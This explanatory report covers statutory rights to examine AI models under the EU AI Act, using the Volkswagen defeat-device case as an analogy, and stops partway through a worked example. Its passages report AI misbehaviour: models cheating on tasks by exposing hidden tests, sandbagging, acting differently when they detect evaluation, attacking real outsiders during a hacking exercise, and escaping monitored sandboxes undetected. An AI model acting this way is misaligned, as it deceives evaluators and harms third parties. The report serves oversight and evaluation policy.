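# Legal rights of regulators and independent experts to examine AI models

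## What it means to have a legal right of access to an AI model

A statutory access right is a legal power to make the developer of an AI model give an outsider access to it, with a penalty for refusal. The outsider is usually a regulator or someone working on its behalf. Access can range from sending the model questions over the internet to using the developer's own systems with the permissions of a staff engineer.

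Legal rights of access attract interest because much of what governments and the public know about a leading AI model comes from the company that sells it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers tested their unreleased models mainly in-house and chose which methods and results to disclose. Outsiders have tested many more models since then, mostly with the developers' consent. In the European Union, the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Until 2 August 2026, it could engage with developers only informally. Christoph (2026) explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that it could compel them from that date.

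### Documents, agreements and compulsion

The word "transparency" covers arrangements that give outsiders very different powers. Some require a developer to publish or hand over documents describing how it trained its model, which tests it ran and which safeguards it added. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission may request technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. It may fine a company for a misleading answer, but it still has only the developer's account of the model. If the documents state that a model gives attackers little help, the claim may be a lie or an honest mistake caused by poor testing, and someone who has only the documents will struggle to detect either.

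Under a voluntary agreement, outsiders get access to the model on terms the developer has accepted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models under such agreements. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described CAISI's latest agreements as building on earlier voluntary ones. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

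Access by consent can be extensive, but the developer keeps some control over it. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a "railfree" version of the model GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report (METR, 2026). METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to interpret the exercise as robust formal oversight.

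A legal power to compel access means the developer no longer chooses whether to grant it. The European Commission now has this power over general-purpose models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access to a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a company that fails to provide it. A legislature could still limit a regulator to sending queries to a model, and that regulator would then be entitled to see less than METR has seen through voluntary access.

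### What each level of access reveals

A tester may want to know whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. What the tester can find out depends on the access the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed taxonomy of access levels, but a handful of levels covers most of what laws and agreements mention.

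API access means sending inputs to a model over a network and receiving its outputs, without seeing inside the model. This is enough for realistic tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks that they must break into step by step. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gave results from May 2026 for a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Success is good evidence that the model has the skill. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or refused, or a filter may have blocked the request. Results also apply only to the version tested, and AISI received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview after writing up its first tests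 of the model.

A reduced-safeguard version lets the tester rule out some of those explanations for failure. The developer weakens or removes the model's refusals and the filters around it, so that testers can see what the model is able to do. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI has developers' cyber filters switched off for this reason, in configurations that the public does not get. Refusals can hide a great deal of ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports how the company's gpt-oss model did on a set of written questions related to biological threats. The released version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had trained to comply, and to be better at biology, outscored human experts. Results like this show the upper limit of a model's ability. To find out whether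 the safeguards on the public product hold up, testers must attack the public version too.

Visible reasoning is the working that a model writes out before it gives an answer. In the cyberattack test, it can help a tester distinguish a model that never found the weakness in a network from one that found it and stopped. It can also help reveal when a model succeeded by cheating. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by putting code in its interim submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half of the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and a tester with only the final scores would not know that the result depended on how the cheating was counted.

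Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model further on examples they choose, to see what a determined attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles to simulate an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The trained model still fell short of o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold for cyberattacks. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model is hiding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that questioning alone was unreliable, but that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models trained to underperform.

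Access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, lets a tester examine the model's internal workings. The tester can record the model's internal signals while it reads vulnerable code and look for signs that it has recognised the flaw, regardless of what it then writes. The tester can also calculate which prompts will get past the model's refusals instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues argue that such methods catch failures that querying misses. They add that querying can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that none does. Understanding the model's internal workings could supply some of the missing evidence, although they concede that the techniques are imperfect and hard to scale.

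An auditor can work on the weights without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor runs analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. Keeping the weights with the developer matters because anyone who holds a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. AISI likewise notes that a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model.

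Employee-level access adds whatever the company's own staff can reach, such as unreleased models, internal test results and the systems that monitor how people use the model. A request under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) may include this access. The tester could learn whether the company is already privately running a model that is better at hacking, and whether its monitoring would detect an attack in progress. Developers have sometimes given part of this access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. In its later work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it wanted such access because models may simply become better at evading a company's monitoring as they improve, and outsiders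 cannot rule that out without deep access to internal systems.

Researchers disagree about how much of this access an auditor should get by default. Cen and Alur (2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*) treat the ability to query the model as the minimum, because it exposes few trade secrets, costs relatively little, and allows the same test to run on differently built models. They accept that queries will sometimes be too little, and want auditors to work out what further evidence a given test requires. Casper and colleagues point to the weaknesses of querying and recommend deeper access wherever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. The two positions are fairly close, since both support going beyond queries in some cases. The gpt-oss score of zero is a strong reason to go beyond querying the public version when testing for dangerous abilities.

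### Why source code says little about a trained model

Several laws mention source code by name, but source code reveals less about an AI model than about an ordinary program. Engineers write the rules that an ordinary program follows, so an expert who reads the code can often work out what it will do. An AI model's source code consists of the human-written programs that train and run it. These programs set up a network of adjustable numbers, feed it data, and change the numbers repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. The final numbers are the model's weights. A model's skill at breaking into a computer network lies in its weights, so an inspector could read every line of the training code without finding it.

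Cen and Alur argue that only the trained model gives direct evidence of how it behaves. One training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the data and the initial weights, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and resistance to attack. Models with the same training data or the same network design can differ in these ways too. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and seeing its weights to inspecting every component as well.

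Source code can still reveal what a developer was aiming for, which matters where intent is legally relevant. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider. Code also saves time, because an auditor who wants to fine-tune a model can reuse the settings the developer has already adjusted. Casper and colleagues class source code as "outside-the-box" information, which supplements access to the model.

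Developers have cited the limits of source code as a reason not to hand it over. When Google lobbied the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is fair when applied to code read in isolation, which is a poor guide to what a trained model will do, but it does not justify refusing access to the weights, or to the code and the model together. EU law makes source code the hardest item for national regulators to obtain. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they may see the source code of certain sensitive AI products only after data and documents have proved insufficient.

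### Who examines the model, and on what terms

Four groups appear in laws and proposals on access. Regulators are public bodies with their own legal powers. Appointed experts are specialists whom a regulator selects to run a test for it, often because it has too few qualified staff. Private auditors are firms or nonprofits that check a company against a standard, often for a fee the company pays. Independent researchers, such as academics, journalists and civil society groups, choose their own questions and often have only the access that any customer has. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors mainly by who hires them, calling an auditor "external" if it has a contract with the company it examines and "third-party" if it does not.

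Five questions make it possible to compare one access right with another.

1. Who may demand access? A power that belongs to a single government office works differently from one that any accredited auditor or university could use.
2. What triggers the demand? Some rules apply to every model before its release. Others require a suspicion, an accident or a gap in the developer's paperwork, and a regulator who has to wait for one of these may arrive after the harm.
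3. What must the developer give? The answer may be documents, API access, a reduced-safeguard version, weights, source code or some mixture, and a vague phrase such as "appropriate access" leaves the two sides to argue about it.
4. What duties bind the recipient? Secrecy and freedom from conflicts of interest are the usual ones. Safe handling matters as well. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with open internet access and developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of them AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and one agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.
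5. What follows refusal? Under Article 101 the fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where access rests on consent alone, a developer that has promised nothing can decline without any legal penalty.

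## Vehicle software: what regulators gained after the Volkswagen emissions scandal

Before regulators sought access to AI models, a fraud led them to seek access to the software in cars. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. US rules define this, roughly, as anything that weakens a car's emission controls in conditions expected in normal use, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen's software kept emissions low in laboratory tests and let them rise on the road. The EU responded with a law that gives regulators access to vehicle software and provides for checks on cars already sold and fines for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

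### How the software detected a test

A manufacturer must show that a new car meets emission limits before selling it. At the time, this meant driving the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver followed a published speed profile. The main US profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Publishing the profile lets any laboratory repeat the test, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

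*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed how Volkswagen used this knowledge. The engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch, calculated a yes-or-no signal called the "acoustic condition". The signal came on when the engine started if temperatures and air pressure were within limits that most ordinary journeys also met. To detect that no test was under way, the software then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed and checked the result against upper and lower bounds around known test profiles. Once the car had gone outside every pair of bounds, the signal went off and the engine changed to its road settings. Later versions held ten profiles. Three also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Turning it more than 20 degrees for about a second counted as evidence of real driving.

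The software treated every drive as a test until sensor data ruled that out. Mistaking a test for ordinary driving could have exposed the fraud, while the opposite mistake only made a car run cleanly on the road for a while, which did Volkswagen little harm. General Motors had used a cruder version of the same idea between 1991 and 1995. Its Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official tests were run with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

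Volkswagen had an engineering motive. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, but it produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, rather than the required 120,000.

### How road tests exposed it

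The investigation began without any suspicion of Volkswagen. In late 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, was looking for a team to measure what European diesel cars emitted on American roads. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

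*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests the money funded. The team mounted portable measuring equipment on three diesel cars and drove them over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The engineers had scanned all three cars for faults beforehand and found none.

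One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx on the five routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. When California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, ran the two dirtiest cars on rollers in its own laboratory, they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.043. Cold engines could not explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with the engines already warm.

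A short or badly chosen road test might have missed the problem. The car that made the long trip averaged six times the emissions limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The report drew no conclusion about intent and warned against generalising from three cars. After the EPA accused Volkswagen in 2015, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens.

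More than a year passed between the measurements and Volkswagen's admission. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. The Air Resources Board tested updated cars and still found high emissions. The Board and the EPA then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted to the device only then. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, said that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated and the Air Resources Board "carried the torch". The regulators' most effective power was to keep next year's cars off the market, and they had grounds to use it because outsiders had measured cars without asking Volkswagen's permission.

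### What the code showed afterwards

After the fraud became public, Contag and colleagues collected 926 firmware images (copies of the software that runs an engine control unit) and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. The images spanned eight years and more than a dozen vehicle models. The researchers had no legal power to demand this material. They took much of the firmware from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and got other files and technical documents from enthusiasts who modify their cars.

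The code was easier to find for people who knew what to look for. The name "acoustic condition" does not suggest an emissions test, and Bosch's diagram of it is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document. Bosch wrote the software, and car makers set values in it, such as the bounds around each test profile. An inspector who had the program without those values could not have told whether the test detection was switched on in a given car. *How they did it* (2017), on jmason.ie, quotes research that found at least one active profile in 333 of the 406 suspect images.

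Code was still valuable as proof. It showed how the cheating produced the suspicious gap between laboratory and road results, and it helped the researchers identify a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, later examined the software of dozens of engine control units. Domke and Burger report that courts often eventually accepted that the logic he found was a defeat device. Code and emissions tests also work well together. For *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles both on rollers and on the road. A discrepancy between the two results helps investigators decide which car's software is worth the long effort of reading.

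### What regulators gained in law

Before the scandal, US law already required a manufacturer seeking approval to list every auxiliary emission control device, which is any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. The manufacturer also had to explain why none of these was a defeat device. Volkswagen left its test detection off the list. The duty to disclose gave the EPA another violation to charge once it knew about the device, but did not help the EPA find it.

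The EPA therefore told car makers on 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, using driving conditions that a car could meet in normal use. It did not tell them what the tests would be. The agency needed no new legislation, because existing rules already allowed it to depart from the standard test profiles when looking for a defeat device.

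Europe needed more reform, because a car approved by one country's authority could be sold throughout the EU and, as ICCT (2015) pointed out, real-world emissions had not fallen in line with official results. ICCT treated Volkswagen's fraud as the illegal extreme of a wider practice of exploiting loopholes. New emissions rules in 2016 required manufacturers to give the approval authority a confidential description of their auxiliary emission strategies, with a justification for each. In 2017, road tests with portable equipment, much like the West Virginia team's, became a binding part of approval for new car types.

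The main reform was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, which has applied since September 2020. It gives national approval authorities, and the test laboratories that work for them, access to whatever vehicle software and algorithms they consider necessary. They can also demand explanations of how the software works. These rights apply whenever a manufacturer seeks approval, so the authority doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing. The access is broader than under the AI Act, which allows regulators to examine source code only as a last resort. A manufacturer that refuses access may be denied approval, without which it cannot sell the car.

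Other powers in the Regulation apply after cars reach the market:

- **National checks.** Each country's market surveillance authority must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with two million registrations owes 50 tests, and at least a fifth of them must concern emissions.
- **Commission tests.** The European Commission can run its own laboratory and road tests. It does not have to wait for a national authority to act, which matters when that authority is reluctant to confront a large domestic employer.
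- **Fines.** The Commission can fine a manufacturer or importer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. For 100,000 cars the maximum would be €3 billion.

The fine per vehicle applies to cars that break the rules, not to a refusal to show code. A European Parliament summary lists separate penalties for falsifying test results and for submitting false declarations or incorrect data. The system took time to put into operation. The Commission's detailed procedure for fines and a further regulation on market surveillance, both listed in nlfnorm.cz's *EU regulations for the automotive industry*, date from 2022.

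### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Access to code works well for some products. Nevada's regulators examine the source code of a gambling machine before a casino may use it, and can later check that the machine still runs the approved program. The code determines how the machine picks an outcome and what it pays, so an expert can learn most of what matters by reading it. A regulator could similarly take a digital fingerprint of an AI model's weights to confirm that a company is still running the version that passed a test. But if a trained model behaves differently under test, there is no readable line of code that shows this.

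Some models show signs of noticing tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presented results from the institute's testing of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. These results are evidence of suspicion, but they do not establish that either model would have acted differently without it.

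Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is what would be expected from a model that behaves better under test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

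OpenAI found nearly the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than it is. The findings are compatible with peralice's, since the line added in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

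In its own audits, Anthropic found internal signals linking a model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot correct a test score for the effect of the model's awareness.

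An AI model can also do harm by mistaking a real situation for a test, whereas a Volkswagen that wrongly detected a test ran more cleanly. Claude Mythos 5 was among the agents that attacked outsiders during AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They doubt that this belief fully explains the attacks, because the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

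The origin of the behaviour also differs. People chose the values that switched on Volkswagen's test detection, so a law could oblige the company to disclose it. An AI model can become sensitive to tests during training without anyone intending it. Its developer may not know, in which case even an honest developer would omit it from a list of declared mechanisms like the one the EPA requires.

Testers often learn of a model's suspicion from its written reasoning, which may be becoming less dependable as a source. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take up to about six minutes. In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed computing environments) while a monitor watched their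 actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these results, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

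The closest AI equivalent of a road test is a test that resembles ordinary use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes an OpenAI method called deployment simulation. An unreleased model responds to a sample of real conversations with models already in service, so it has fewer clues that it is in a test. An outside tester would struggle to copy the method without the developer's help, because the developer holds the conversations. The West Virginia engineers could test a car on the road without Volkswagen's help and without Volkswagen seeing what they did. Testers of commercial AI models usually send every question to the developer's servers, which is one reason independent researchers want their own right of access.

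Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, wants outside testers to have access to a model's internals as well. They could then look for signs of suspicion that never appear in the written reasoning, and alter the internal signals associated with suspicion to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This would be closer to the firmware study than reading a developer's training code would be.

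## The European Commission's power to examine general-purpose AI models

The European Commission can legally demand much of the internal access that Apollo Research wants for outside testers. Under Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may receive a warning about a general-purpose AI model, question its developer, examine the model and order changes. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. Most of the practical detail is in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026.

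### Which models the powers cover

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation, since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The leading models of 2026 came out too late to qualify for this extension.

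Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or images (PPC Land, 2026). The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission also has wider powers over these models.

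### How a case can begin

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, alerts it to systemic risks, and can prompt the Commission to investigate. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may come from any one country. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission.

The European Commission's text of Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The second ground would matter if a developer had failed to tell the Commission that it was building such a model. An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information that the panel gathered itself. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least half of the members plus one, or 31 of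 the 60, to support an alert.

The panel has no right of its own to examine a model. It can ask the Commission to put questions to a developer if it needs the answers for its work and the request is proportionate. Otherwise, it depends on public evidence and its members' own research. An alert from the panel does not oblige the Commission to act. If the Commission decides to use its powers in response, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the EU's member states.

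Companies that build products on someone else's model can also start a case if they believe the model's developer has broken the Act. They can use the complaints channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office has a tool for whistleblowers and may also open an inquiry on its own initiative.

### From questions to an evaluation

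*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice for checking compliance. The AI Office had held these for a year before August 2026 and expected to intensify them afterwards. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", in which the AI Office asks about a developer's internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. This step is optional, so a developer cannot insist on it to delay a request.

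The next step is usually an information request under Article 91. The European Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It must also warn the developer about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

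Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself for two purposes:

- It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act. This applies to every general-purpose model, but only where the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient.
- It may investigate systemic risks at EU level. This applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act mentions a panel alert as a particular reason to investigate, but does not require one.

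If the AI Office is worried that a model is dangerous, it could examine the model without first requesting information. For an ordinary compliance check, it must request information first and can examine the model only if that information is insufficient. Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so a developer that has sent thousands of pages may argue that they are enough.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation, but it does not need the Board's consent. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March 2027. Article 92 does not state whether the AI Office can consult the Board in writing between meetings, which could matter in an emergency.

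### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 itself mentions only API access, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". Developers could have argued for years about whether this phrase covered the weights. The European Commission settled much of that question in the Implementing Regulation. Access may extend to:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
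- internal access, including everything the developer's own employees can reach;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

The last of these appears broad enough for the tests on internal signals of suspicion that Apollo recommends. The Regulation allows the Commission to ask for more than employee-level access. However, the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice would not obviously justify a visit to the company's data centre.

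The Commission makes each request through a decision that specifies the components, tools and conditions of access and sets a time limit. The decision may also set minimum standards for how quickly the model responds and how many queries it can handle. These details can determine whether an evaluation is possible, because a developer could otherwise make hundreds of test runs impractical by slowing the connection.

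Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially impedes" an appropriate evaluation. The Regulation does not explicitly mention reduced-safeguard versions, but this rule probably covers the filters around a model when the evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do. Refusals learned in training are harder to classify because they are part of the model itself. With the weights and fine-tuning tools, the Commission's testers could remove these refusals themselves.

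The Commission may also require a developer to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might learn what the regulator suspected, or train its next model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed its software around a known test. But logs also help a developer notice when a model is attacking outsiders, as some models did in AISI's hacking exercise, so an evaluator that has logging turned off would need good monitoring of its own.

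### Who may carry out an evaluation

The Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts by inviting applications, and can keep a list of suitable candidates, which would save weeks in an urgent case. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary rules on public contracts.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and contracts the expert has had with any developer, including the one under examination, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, promise secrecy and stay independent throughout the appointment.

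A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might struggle to find anyone suitable, because many of the people who have tested leading models, including METR's staff, did so under agreements with developers. Christoph described the pool of independent evaluators qualified to examine the most advanced models as even smaller than the AI Office's small team.

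A developer may send the Commission reasoned objections if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this lack, if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to keep confidential information secure.

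### Orders, interim measures and fines

If an evaluation reveals a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to tell the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may also tell the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall would achieve little if anyone can download the model's weights.

Of these orders, only the order to reduce a systemic risk requires the Commission to have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that delays the evaluation therefore also delays this order. The Act sets no similar condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, although the measure must be necessary and appropriate.

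If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct and the Commission makes no formal finding that they broke the law. Such a settlement could make a model safer much sooner than a long court case would, but its value depends on how precise the promises are.

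The Commission may order interim measures, such as stopping a developer from making a model available, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough by itself. The Implementing Regulation provides for interim measures, but Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention them. A developer might therefore challenge a measure by arguing that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted.

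The European Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, mishandles an information request, ignores an order or fails to provide access. Article 101 contains no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

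In some other areas of EU law, the Commission can also impose daily payments that accumulate until a company complies. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when explaining how to set the amount of a penalty, but it gives no rate for them and expressly authorises only fines. A wealthy developer might choose to pay one fine rather than give the Commission access to its weights, although the Commission could presumably make a new request and fine the developer again.

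### How the final rules differ from the draft

The Commission published a draft of the Implementing Regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Several points in the draft, as described by PPC Land, can be compared with the final text.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the Commission's access | The developer may have to "disable and remove" them | The developer may have to "disable" them |
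| Employee-level access | One item in the list of possible access | Access may include this level "but is not limited to" it |
| Experts' past contracts | The 12 months before the evaluation | At least the 12 months before |
| Usual way of choosing experts | An open and transparent selection procedure | A call for applications, with an optional standing list |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

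The revised text gives developers a week longer than the draft did to defend themselves, and lets them leave their logging software installed while it is switched off. It keeps the most intrusive parts of the draft, including access to weights, hosting systems and anything available to employees.

AI & Partners, a business association based in the Netherlands, had objected to employee-level access on the day the draft appeared. It argued that the phrase set an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", and proposed limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate. The objection has some force, because one company may let most of its engineers open the weights while another allows only a handful to do so, and the regulator would then get different access at each. The final Regulation reduces the problem by requiring each decision to specify the access in detail.

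The association also complained that a developer could not contest the terms of access before having to comply, citing the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The final text did not add a way to do this. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts, but doing so does not automatically suspend the decision.

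The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), it welcomed the legal certainty the draft would bring and made seven recommendations. These were meant to ensure that evaluations were rigorous and independent and that the Commission could enforce the Act effectively against developers that did not comply.

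The Commission had planned to adopt the Regulation by the end of June. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's powers became available.

### An example: from alert to fine

Suppose that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. It has released a model with systemic risk, and university researchers find that the model can plan attacks on electricity networks. A case might then proceed as follows:

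1. Thirty-one members of the scientific panel vote to send an alert, which includes the researchers' results. The AI Office informs the AI Board.
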